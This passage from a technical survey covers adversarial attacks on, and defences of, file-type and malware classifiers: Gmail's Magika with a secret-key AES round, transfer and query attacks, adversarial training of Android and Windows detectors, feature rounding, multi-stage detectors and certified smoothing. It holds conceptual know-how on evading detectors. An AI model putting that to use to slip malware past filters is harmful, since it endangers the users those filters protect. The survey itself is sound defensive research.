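- **Another architecture.** The private network has a different number or size of layers.
- **Hidden offsets.** The private model still takes 1,536 bytes, but from slightly different places in the file, which Google keeps secret.
- **Gradient unpairing.** Google alters the public model so that attacks prepared on it are less likely to work on the private one.

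Gradient unpairing, which the paper calls similarity unpairing and credits to Hong and colleagues, needs more explanation. If the public and private models have similar gradients, changes that mislead one will tend to mislead the other. Google would therefore fine-tune the public model to minimise

$$L\big(f_{\text{public}}(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\cos\big(g_{\text{public}}(x),\, g_{\text{private}}(x)\big),$$

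where $g$ is the gradient of each model's loss with respect to the input. The first term keeps the public model accurate. The second is large when the two gradients point the same way, so reducing it pushes them apart.

None of the four defences had much effect on clean accuracy, but all of them weakened as the attacker trained more substitutes.

| Defence | One substitute model | Many substitute models |
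|---|---|---|
| Another seed | 35% attack success with 10 changed bytes | Nearly as effective as a white-box attack |
| Another architecture | Less success than with the same architecture | Success rises with the number and variety of models |
| Hidden offsets | Much less success | Above 90%, using up to 4,096 models |
| Gradient unpairing | Less success | 90% success needs far fewer changed bytes |

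An attacker who had the real parameters and changed 10 bytes succeeded about 90% of the time. Training with a new seed would hide those parameters, but the attacker could still look for a file that fools many separately trained models at once. Such a file probably exploits something they have all learned, which the private model has probably learned too.

Hidden offsets fail for a similar reason. The offsets moved each segment by at most a few hundred bytes, so an attacker could train substitute models on many of the possible offsets. An attacker who first used the private model's outputs to narrow down the offsets needed fewer substitutes, but still more than against a model without this defence.

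One advantage of gradient unpairing is that it leaves Gmail's own model unchanged. But attackers can still train new substitute models, and they don't have to start from the public one.

A different architecture could also lower accuracy on clean files. Nasr and colleagues accepted any substitute with at least 95% accuracy, a threshold 4 points below the original's, so Google would have to check the particular design it chose.

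### Adversarial training

Nasr and colleagues then trained a private model on a mix of clean files and files altered to fool the public model. They limited the alterations to 5, 10 or 15 bytes per file.

| Bytes changed in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 15 | Below 90% |

Training against 10 changed bytes raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, and training against 15 raises it to more than ten times the original rate. Magika processes hundreds of billions of files a week for Google. The increase from 1% to 3% would mean 2 billion more misidentified files for every 100 billion processed. This is a rough estimate because, unlike real traffic, the test set had equal numbers of each file type.

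The hardened models resisted small changes better, but attacks almost always succeeded once they exceeded the budget used in training. This is a serious weakness for files, because an attacker has little reason to keep the changes small. Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes to help compare defences, but acknowledge that a determined attacker could change more.

The experiment tested only a limited form of adversarial training. The standard method generates new attacks against the model as it trains, but this experiment used only files altered to fool the public model, which stayed the same. Training against the current model might have given better protection, though it might also have lowered clean accuracy further.

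The researchers also didn't test the hardened model against growing numbers of substitutes. They expected attackers to harden their substitutes in the same way, and considered the loss of accuracy reason enough to drop the defence.

### One round of AES

The deployed defence borrows from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. Each standard round of AES replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves bytes around within the block, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with key material. Encrypting a message normally takes at least ten rounds. Gmail's defence uses one:

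1. Take 1,536 bytes from the file, as Magika normally does.
2. Divide them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
3. Apply one AES round to each block with a secret key.
4. Give the scrambled bytes to a model trained on files scrambled with the same key.

Like image purification, this transforms the input before the model classifies it, but it makes the effect of the attacker's changes hard to predict instead of trying to remove them. An attacker chooses each new byte for its effect on substitute models, which use other keys. Gmail's key turns that byte into different values, so a change that misled the substitutes may have little effect on the real model. There are also far too many keys to try. Even the shortest AES key has $2^{128}$ possible values, whereas a few thousand models were enough to defeat the hidden offsets.

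One round would be much too weak to keep a message secret, but here the attacker never sees the scrambled bytes and has to guess how they affect the model's answer.

The model can still learn from scrambled files because the key doesn't change, so identical blocks always give identical results. Partly similar blocks stay partly similar for only one round. PDF files, for example, often begin with "%PDF-1.4" or "%PDF-1.7". If the rest of the first block is the same, the two blocks differ in one byte. After one standard AES round, they differ in four bytes and still match in the other twelve. After two rounds, the difference has spread through all 16 bytes, and the model can no longer detect that the files began almost identically.

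This explains why more rounds destroy useful patterns. Nasr and colleagues report clean accuracy for this defence in a graph, and describe the loss as small with one round and significant with additional rounds. They also tried a mode of AES in which each block affects the next, so a harmless difference near the start of a file changes everything after it. This mode greatly reduced accuracy.

One round adds a negligible amount of computing time, less than a microsecond per file. That is under 1/5,000 of the time Magika needed in its original speed test.

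To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 bytes changed, about 3% of the model's input, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not be due to transfer from the substitute models, since changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes.

Comparing this result with the original attack, which succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes, exaggerates the benefit of AES. The original attacker had the model's parameters and the later one didn't, so some of the improvement comes from keeping the parameters private. The comparison with hidden offsets is also slightly uneven, because that attacker had up to 4,096 substitute models and the attacker facing AES had 512. Still, using 512 models is a substantial effort, and the attack remained weak even with a generous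 number of changes.

### If the key leaks

Secret-key defences follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) applies this principle to machine learning. Google can therefore publish the method, and Nasr and colleagues have released code for it alongside Magika.

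However, an attacker who obtained both the key and the model's parameters could run a white-box attack, which Nasr and colleagues expect could succeed. Replacing a leaked key would also take longer than changing a password, because the model was trained on files scrambled with that key and Google would have to train a new model. Training the first version of Magika took nearly seven days on a single machine, so a large company could manage the delay, provided that it noticed the leak.

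### Attacks that query the deployed model

Query attacks are a more immediate concern. The attacker submits many versions of a file to the real system and learns from its outputs, without needing the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attacking the deployed model directly can work better than relying on substitute models, and that a large enough search can defeat the defence.

In experiments on images, the difference can be large. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed scrambling small blocks of an image with a secret key, on the theory that attackers without the key would learn nothing useful about the model. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested this kind of defence on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, using the key to shuffle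 the pixels within each block. The gradient attack in the table is AutoAttack's version of PGD with the ordinary loss, run without the key. Square Attack is a query attack.

| Vision transformer | Clean accuracy | Gradient attack without the key | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% |
| One keyed model | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% |
| Average of four keyed models | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% |
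| Random selection from four keyed models | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% |

A single keyed model lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy. The gradient attack had almost no effect on it, but Square Attack reduced its accuracy to less than 1%.

The 76.50% in the last row probably overstates the protection against an adaptive attack. For each image, the system averages the outputs of three or four of its four models, chosen at random, so the same query can give different results. There are only five possible combinations, so an attacker could remove most of the randomness by averaging the results of repeated queries, and the fixed average of all four models scored only 1.54%. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* also reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks can get around an earlier keyed defence.

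Square Attack might not work as well against Gmail as it did in these results, because it uses a model's scores, which Gmail doesn't reveal, and makes small changes to pixels rather than to bytes in a working file.

*PubDef* (2023) proposes a defence only against transfer attacks prepared on publicly available models, and excludes query attacks by assumption. The paper calls this assumption reasonable for malware detection because a failed attempt exposes the attacker immediately, or because the system may have separate protection against repeated queries. Email only partly fits the assumption, because a sender who controls the receiving account can see whether an attachment arrives, as the researchers did in their demonstration. Gmail's keyed model therefore depends on other measures to limit or detect repeated attempts.

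### Would it work for harder tasks?

Nasr and colleagues doubt that the defence will suit every classifier. They think it works for Magika because file types differ so much that the model can still tell them apart after the scrambling. A PDF and a PNG image, for example, have different headers, structures and typical bytes. Classifiers that rely on subtler patterns might lose much more accuracy.

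Separating harmful programs from harmless ones of the same type could be such a task, as could diagnosis from faint tissue texture. The small loss in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is encouraging, but shuffling pixels alters the data less than a round of AES does, because each pixel changes position but keeps its value. CIFAR-10 photographs also show large, distinct objects. Anyone who wants to use AES this way on another task would need to measure the loss in accuracy there first.

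### Changes to Magika since the study

Google has continued to develop the public model. *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published that November, introduced a version that recognises more than 200 file types and has a faster program written in Rust. Because some file types are rare, Google included synthetic files made with its Gemini model in the training data. The announcement lists better accuracy on text formats, and Google's project page, *Magika*, still gives an average precision and recall of about 99%, but neither mentions a defence against adversarial examples. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026), a September paper on a competing method, still describes Magika's reported performance as the state of the art.

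Nasr and colleagues attacked the first version, so their figure of 13 bytes may not apply to the current version, which has a slightly different architecture. But the current version's parameters are also public. A company that installs the public version as a security filter doesn't get the private model and secret key that protect Gmail.

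## Malware detectors for Windows and Android: training against changing attacks

Unlike Gmail's file identifier, which only names a file's type, a malware detector must determine whether a program is harmful. Adversarial training is harder to apply to these detectors because the altered programs used as training examples must still run. Malware and the methods of disguising it also keep changing. Recent studies have hardened some Android and Windows detectors with little loss of accuracy on unaltered programs, but the protection often failed against kinds of alteration not used in training.

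### Adversarial training with working programs

The Android detector DREBIN turns each app into a long list of zeros and ones, which record whether it has properties such as permissions. An attacker can usually change a 0 to a 1 by adding something to the app, but changing a 1 to a 0 means removing something that the malware may need.

Write $z$ for a program, $\phi(z)$ for its features (the list of numbers) and $\Delta(z)$ for the altered versions of the program that still behave as intended. Adversarial training then solves

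$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\left[\,\max_{z' \in \Delta(z)} L\big(\theta,\, \phi(z'),\, y\big)\right].$$

This has the same form as adversarial training for images, but the inner search is much slower. A gradient shows which features to change, but not how to build a program with those changes, so the defender must try changes on real programs. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, producing one altered Windows program took 45 seconds on average, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD to alter a list of features. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, likewise attribute the heavy computation in adversarial training to the many altered programs it needs.

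The examples that took little computation to make were a poor substitute. The researchers retrained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on examples made from 1,500 malicious Windows programs. They then attacked it with altered programs that still worked.

| Examples added in retraining | Clean accuracy | Detected malware still caught under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
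| Feature lists altered by PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| Altered working programs | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Using four times as many PGD examples didn't help. PGD's changes were smaller than those of the real attack and pointed in a different direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.39 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Training on working programs gave much better protection and slightly raised clean accuracy. But the same attack generated both the training and test examples, so the 95.24% may not apply to other attacks.

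In 2024, researchers still knew little about how well adversarial training works for malware detectors in practice. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a type of model used by a well-known antivirus company and concluded that standard adversarial training could not be applied to it without changes. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) described the effect of adversarial training on robustness and on performance with unaltered inputs as under-explored.

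### Hardening seven Android detectors

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training on seven Android malware detectors, ranging from linear models to neural networks. They used 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested it on apps from later years. Mixing the years would have inflated the scores, because detectors could have learned from malware newer than the apps they were tested on.

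The attacks add pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious one. The researchers worked out in advance how each piece changes the features, so they didn't have to rebuild an app at every step. They assumed the additions wouldn't break the malware because nothing is removed from it. But *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that keeping altered Android apps working is still far from solved, so some of the simulated attacks might fail in practice.

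REPLICANT is an attacking program that learns by trial and error which pieces to add. To harden a detector, McFadden and colleagues repeated these steps 15 times:

1. Train a new attacker against the current detector.
2. Collect all the altered apps that evade the detector during this training.
3. Add them to the training data, labelled as malware.
4. Retrain the detector.

They compared this with training on examples from APG, an earlier attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. APG picks the additions that most lower the detector's malware score for each app, and tends to reuse a small set of them. The table shows average white-box attack success rates for the seven hardened detectors.

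| Source of training examples | Success of REPLICANT attack | Success of APG attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training on REPLICANT's examples protected the detectors better than training on APG's examples, even against APG. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of REPLICANT's examples, since an attacker that is still learning tries many different combinations. However, after REPLICANT training, APG still succeeded 51.2% of the time against HCC, a neural-network detector. Training on APG's examples gave a linear detector no protection, even against APG.

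These rates can't be converted directly into robust accuracy because the researchers attacked only malware that all seven detectors already recognised. They report a misclassification rate of 63.8% for malware from 2022 even without an attack.

### The cost in the first month and over three years

McFadden and colleagues measured clean performance with the F1-score, which falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. The "REPLICANT" and "APG" columns give results for detectors hardened with those methods.

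| Detector | First month, standard | First month, REPLICANT | First month, APG | Three years, standard | Three years, REPLICANT | Three years, APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 80.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 24.7 | 32.2 | 28.9 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 23.5 | 31.8 | 25.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 28.4 |
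| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.5 | 23.9 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 77.6 | 28.6 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 71.3 | 36.0 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 27.8 |

In the first month, REPLICANT training, which gave more protection, lowered the average F1-score by 5.6 points, while APG training lowered it by 3.1. One possible reason is that the altered apps contain a lot of harmless code but are labeled as malware, which could make a detector more likely to flag harmless apps. The results don't separate false alarms from missed malware, so they can't confirm this.

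Three detectors account for most of the 5.6-point loss. SecSVM lost 17.9 points, DRMD 10.9 and the linear SVM 8.0, while none of the others lost more than 1.5. The random forest did particularly well, losing 1.5 points, and the two attacks then succeeded only 1.9% and 3.7% of the time.

Over three years, the order reversed, and detectors hardened with REPLICANT scored an average of 2.8 points higher than standard ones, and those hardened with APG 1.1 points higher. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered apps work as extra malware variants and help a detector recognise later malware. Only four of the seven detectors improved with either method. All the three-year scores are very low, so adversarial training doesn't replace regular updates.

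### Updating a hardened detector

The scores fall because of drift, some of which attackers cause. According to *Trident* (2026), many malware developers submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. The usual remedy is active learning, in which experts regularly label selected new files and the detector's developers retrain it on them. This works, but expert labelling is slow and expensive.

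McFadden and colleagues simulated monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps, choosing those the detector classified with the least confidence. They also tried a combined method that alters each month's new malware with REPLICANT and adds the altered versions to the update.

| Training | Three-year F1-score | White-box attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Standard, monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
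| Hardened once, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates with altered malware | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates gradually weakened the hardened detectors' protection. Adding altered malware to each update preserved nearly all of it, but the F1-score was 0.8 points lower than that of a standard detector given ordinary updates.

The attackers in this test were weak, however, because McFadden and colleagues trained them only once, at the start, and didn't let them adapt to the updated detectors. Against the detectors that were hardened once, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time here but 9.9% of the time in the earlier white-box test. An attacker that also kept learning would therefore probably succeed against the combined method more than 0.6% of the time.

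Attackers can also find new ways to alter an app. To test the effect, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the available code pieces. The REPLICANT attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when it had the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the pieces. Nearly all the protection disappeared, even though the new pieces were of the same general kind as the old ones. A defender would therefore have to look for new methods of alteration as well as new malware.

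### Protection against one attack but not another

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) hardened AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to cope with drift. AdvDA learns from a large set of older labelled files and a small set of newer ones, and is trained to represent both sets in the same way. They updated it each month with 500 new labelled files and tested it on the following month's malware, from August to December 2024. In a typical month, over 40% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

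AdvDA converts each program into an image and classifies the image with a ResNet-18. The researchers attacked it in two ways. PGD changes the image's pixels directly and may produce an image that no working program would have. MalGuise changes the program itself, rerouting some of its internal steps without affecting what it does.

The nine models compared are the undefended detector, six hardened with PGD and two hardened with MalGuise. Some training runs altered only the new files, and others altered the old files too. The "alternative" rows use a version of PGD designed to change the model's output on old files as much as possible, without using the files' labels. All detection and attack figures are averages over five months and three false positive rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%).

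| Hardening | Clean true positive rate | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% | 0.24 |
| PGD at 2/255, new files | 68.4% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 0.71 |
| PGD at 2/255, new and old files | 66.6% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 0.90 |
| PGD at 2/255, alternative | 69.0% | 86.7% | 11.6% | 1.08 |
| PGD at 8/255, new files | 58.8% | 79.5% | 14.1% | 0.71 |
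| PGD at 8/255, new and old files | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 0.90 |
| PGD at 8/255, alternative | 60.1% | 15.6% | 14.8% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise, new files | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, new and old files | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% | 18.40 |

Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training against PGD gave no reliable protection against MalGuise, whose success rate stayed between 10% and 15%. Differences within that range mean little because the results varied a lot from month to month. Li and colleagues explain that PGD makes small changes all over the image, while MalGuise changes only a few places, so learning to ignore one kind of change doesn't help with the other.

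The loss in ordinary accuracy also depended on which files were used for training. Hardening with MalGuise on new files alone lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware by 0.3 percentage points. Adding altered versions of the old malware reduced MalGuise's success rate by another 1.9 points, but the model then missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware. Li and colleagues think this happened because the altered old files replaced the originals in training and resembled neither ordinary old malware nor the new malware in the test.

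Lucas, Pai and colleagues report in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* that training against some types of attack can increase robustness to others. Training against REPLICANT also protected Android detectors against APG, but both attacks draw on the same set of code pieces. Protection may carry over between attacks that exploit similar changes, but defenders can't assume it will otherwise.

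### Why one robustness score isn't enough

In Li and colleagues' study, the MalGuise attack succeeded least often against a model that detects only 31.3% of unaltered malware. If each model's attack success rate applied to all the malware it normally detects, that model would catch about 30% of all malware under attack, compared with 61% for the undefended model and 66% for the one hardened on new files alone. This comparison is rough because the researchers attacked only malware that all nine models had detected. Those samples were probably easier to recognise than most, and one test used only 54 of them.

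A robustness score also depends on the alarm threshold, because a threshold that raises fewer false alarms is easier for an attacker to evade. For the model trained with PGD at 2/255 on new files, a PGD attack of the same size succeeded 40% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.5% and 18% of the time at a rate of 2%.

An attack's success also depends on the detector's design. MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time against the undefended AdvDA, but more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes. Li and colleagues suspect that AdvDA's network overlooks small local changes. PGD always defeated the same undefended model, so a low success rate for MalGuise is weak evidence that a detector can resist other attacks.

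Someone choosing a detector needs its clean true and false positive rates, along with separate results for each attack family. Even results for many families cover only the attacks that researchers have tried. Certified detectors avoid this dependence on particular attacks because they come with a proof of robustness to every change in a stated set.

### Rounding the features when the model is unsure

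Input preprocessing is another way to protect a malware detector. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) apply coarser rounding to a program's features when the model is unsure about the program. The features are numbers calculated from the file, such as how often each byte value occurs, so rounding them does not change the file's bytes.

The defence runs the network ten times on each file, randomly switching off different parts each time, and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. It then chooses 8, 6 or 4 bits of precision, using fewer bits for more uncertain files. With $b$ bits, it rounds each feature value to the nearest multiple of $2^{8-b}$.

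At 4 bits, every value is rounded to a multiple of 16. Both 100 and 103 become 96, so an attacker gains nothing by changing one to the other. But 105 becomes 112, so changing 100 to 105 changes the result by 16. For uncertain files, the defence also gives weight to a second classifier, which uses features that the researchers consider harder to manipulate.

They tested the method on 200,000 Windows programs from EMBER, a public malware dataset.

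| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | Reported computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 72.3% | 1× |
| Rounding and second classifier | 91.0% | 34.4% | 1.76× |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 28.6% | 10× |

Both defences reduced clean accuracy only slightly, by 0.4 points for rounding and 0.6 for adversarial training. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't establish that rounding preserves more accuracy, which is supposed to be its main advantage. Rounding also let through more attacks.

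That advantage is doubtful. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi define the cost as the time needed to classify a file, but adversarial training changes a network's parameters, not the number of calculations it performs. A hardened network should therefore run as fast as a standard one of the same design. The factor of ten resembles the extra training time they cite for adversarial training, which is 8 to 12 times the usual amount. If they confused the two, adversarial training would be more robust and faster in daily use than rounding, which would save time only during training.

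The detector's clean accuracy of 91.0% is also less impressive than it looks. The detector catches 93.0% of malware, so if half the test set is malware, its false positive rate is about 11%. A mail server using the detector at this threshold would wrongly flag about 110,000 of every million harmless files.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi ran an adaptive attack that used a smooth approximation of the rounding and averaged over the random runs. It succeeded 31.5% of the time, but an ordinary attack in the same study succeeded 37.2% of the time. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the ordinary attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. The lower figure suggests that the adaptive test was too weak, and the true worst-case success rate could be well above 37.2%. Räber and colleagues also found that image compression looked effective until they used stronger adaptive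 attacks.

### Detectors with several stages

Commercial antivirus products usually combine several detectors, so a weakness in one model need not defeat the whole system. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built 37 versions of such a system to compare accuracy, speed and robustness. Each version has three stages:

1. **Signatures.** The system compares the file with patterns from known malware and a list of known harmless programs.
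2. **Static analysis.** A model based on decision trees examines the file without running it and estimates the probability that it is malware.
3. **Dynamic analysis.** An emulator imitates Windows and runs the program, and a neural network examines what it does.

Emulating a file takes about 8.1 seconds, compared with 0.26 seconds to extract its features for static analysis. The standard version emulates every file that the first two stages haven't flagged, including nearly all harmless ones, so it takes at least 4 seconds per file on average.

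The other 36 versions save time by classifying some files early. If the static model's estimate is at most $\delta$, the system classifies the file as harmless, and if it is at least $1-\delta$, as malware. Only the files in between go to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tried 12 values of $\delta$, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. They combined each value with three training schemes, two of which trained one or both models only on files that the earlier stages had not classified.

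Filtering made the system roughly ten times faster. On unaltered files, larger values of $\delta$ also improved detection, because the dynamic model is less accurate than the static one. The fastest version to train used the largest $\delta$ and trained its dynamic model on 3,373 emulator reports instead of 67,611. It still caught about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

The drawback was lower robustness to attack. The researchers altered 700 malicious programs in several ways and counted a program as detected only if the system caught every altered version. By this worst-case measure, the slow standard version was the most robust under almost all conditions, and the versions with both models trained on filtered data were the least. With $\delta = 0.037$, an attacker only has to push the static model's estimate below 3.7% to avoid the emulator. If the file reaches the emulator,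 a dynamic model trained on so few reports stops almost none of the attacks.

A moderate setting of $\delta = 0.003$ was a better compromise. With both models trained on filtered data, worst-case detection was on average less than 10% below that of the standard version. Ponte and colleagues recommend the moderate setting when no single requirement dominates, and the standard version when robustness matters most and users can wait several seconds for each file.

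The signatures also worked much better when they were secret. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of altered programs when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Secrecy is hard to maintain because many antivirus products store their signatures on the user's computer, where an attacker can study them.

Even unsuccessful attacks can slow a detector down. Altered files are often larger, so static analysis takes longer, and those that get past the first two stages take up time in the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could use this to overload a system.

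Their worst-case figures are probably too favourable. They prepared attacks against the first two stages, or against a substitute model, and then tested them on the complete system. They didn't let the attacker learn from the complete system's outputs, because every attempt could require a slow emulation, and they didn't try to disguise a program's behaviour during emulation. None of the 37 versions used adversarial training, so it is still unclear whether a hardened static model would make fast filtering safer.

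## Malware detectors with mathematical guarantees

Hardening a malware detector against one kind of alteration often leaves it vulnerable to another. A certificate guarantees that no change within a stated set will alter the detector's verdict on a file. Certified detectors have lost as little as one or two percentage points of accuracy on unaltered files. But the guarantees cover smaller changes than attackers can make, and some of the detectors are very slow.

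These detectors use smoothing, which classifies many partial or randomly altered versions of a file and takes a vote. An attacker who changes a small part of the file can affect only some of the versions, so a large majority is hard to overturn. Randomised smoothing samples the versions at random, so its guarantees hold only with high probability. Derandomised smoothing removes this uncertainty by classifying every version in a fixed set.

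### A vote of 100 chunks

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a derandomised detector that divides a Windows program into consecutive chunks of, for example, 512 bytes. The detector classifies each chunk separately and returns the majority verdict.

Suppose the detector classifies 70 of a file's 100 chunks as malware and 30 as harmless. At worst, every chunk the attacker alters switches from malware to harmless. Altering 19 chunks would then leave a majority of 51 to 49 for malware, so the verdict would stand. Altering 20 could produce a tie, but this detector counts ties as malware, so the attacker would need to alter at least 21.

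Each switched vote reduces the lead by two. If $n_m$ chunks vote malware and $n_b$ vote harmless, a malware verdict is safe against $\Delta$ altered chunks when

$$n_m \ge n_b + 2\Delta.$$

Overwriting one continuous block of $p$ bytes can affect at most $\lceil p/z \rceil + 1$ chunks of $z$ bytes, because the block may start in the middle of a chunk. The verdict on the example file therefore cannot change if the attacker overwrites any single block of up to 9,728 bytes, or 19% of the file. Scattered changes are more dangerous, because changing 21 single bytes, each in a different chunk, could in theory reverse the verdict.

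### When inserted bytes shift the chunks

This argument fails if the attacker inserts bytes instead of overwriting them. One extra byte near the start of a file shifts everything after it by one place. Nearly every chunk then changes slightly, so nearly every vote could change.

Gibert and colleagues solve this by adding zeros to the header and to each section (the blocks that make up a Windows program) until each fills a whole number of chunks. Content inserted between two sections then gets its own chunks and leaves the others unchanged. The attacker can add votes for "harmless" but can't change existing votes, and would need 40 new chunks to tie a vote of 70 to 30. This works only for insertions between sections, at the end of a section or file, or in new sections. Bytes inserted in the middle of a section still shift the rest of it.

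The published rule for insertions also requires a lead that is one vote too small. It allows for one original chunk that shares space with the inserted content, but counts the loss of that chunk's vote as one instead of two. Correcting this makes little difference to the results.

### Random deletion and edit distance

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) handles shifting differently. Its detector makes each version of a file by deleting most of the bytes at random and closing the gaps. The paper measures the attacker's changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. Inserting a byte at the start of a file shifts everything after it, but the edit distance is only 1.

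Deleting bytes is enough to protect against all three kinds of edit. If the attacker inserts a byte and the detector happens to delete it, the remaining bytes are a version the original file could also have produced, so the vote is the same. If the attacker removes a byte, the altered file produces the same versions that the original produces when the detector deletes that byte.

Suppose the attacker substitutes $r$ bytes and the detector deletes each byte with probability $p$. All the substituted bytes disappear from a share $p^r$ of the versions. Even if the attacker wins every vote in the remaining versions, the share of correct votes falls by at most $1-p^r$. If that share was originally $\mu$, the verdict is safe as long as

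$$\mu - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \le \frac{\log\left(\tfrac{3}{2} - \mu\right)}{\log p}.$$

Substitutions are the worst case, so the same limit covers any mixture of edits. When the detector deletes 99.5% of the bytes, a unanimous vote certifies the result against edits of up to 138 bytes, and a 90% majority certifies it against edits of up to 101 bytes.

A program has too many possible versions to classify them all, so the detector uses 1,000 random versions to choose the verdict and another 4,000 to calculate a cautious lower estimate of $\mu$. Each certificate holds with 95% probability.

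### What the two detectors achieved

Huang and colleagues applied random deletion to MalConv, the network that reads a program's raw bytes. They trained it on about 42,000 Windows programs from the Sleipnir2 dataset and tested it on about 14,000 others.

| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certificate, bytes | Largest possible certificate, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 98.9% | None | None |
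| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At 99.5% deletion, the detector lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy (the share of verdicts that were both correct and certified) was 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes. The median certificate covered only 0.06% of a file's length. Clean accuracy fell further on VTFeed, a larger collection from a commercial scanning service, from 98.9% to 92.1% at 97% deletion and to 86.9% at 99% deletion. The paper's text puts the VTFeed loss at no more than 7%, but its table shows 12 points at 99% deletion.

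Gibert and colleagues tested the chunk method on BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. They kept about 77,000 files of at most 1 MB and used the newest for testing. They report a clean accuracy loss of about 2 points, which matches the average over their three networks and four chunk sizes. The losses ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 points. On the validation files, one network lost more than 11 points, so the average may understate the risk.

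The table shows certified accuracy for MalConv. Its clean accuracy was 97.0% without the defence and about 96% with it, at either chunk size.

| Size of change, as a share of the file | Overwriting, 512-byte chunks | Overwriting, 4,096-byte chunks | Insertion, 512-byte chunks | Insertion, 4,096-byte chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
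| 20% | 88.2% | 83.5% | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 49.1% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 43.1% | 32.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These certificates are far larger than those from random deletion, mainly because they cover only changes to one continuous block, while random deletion covers edits scattered anywhere in the file.

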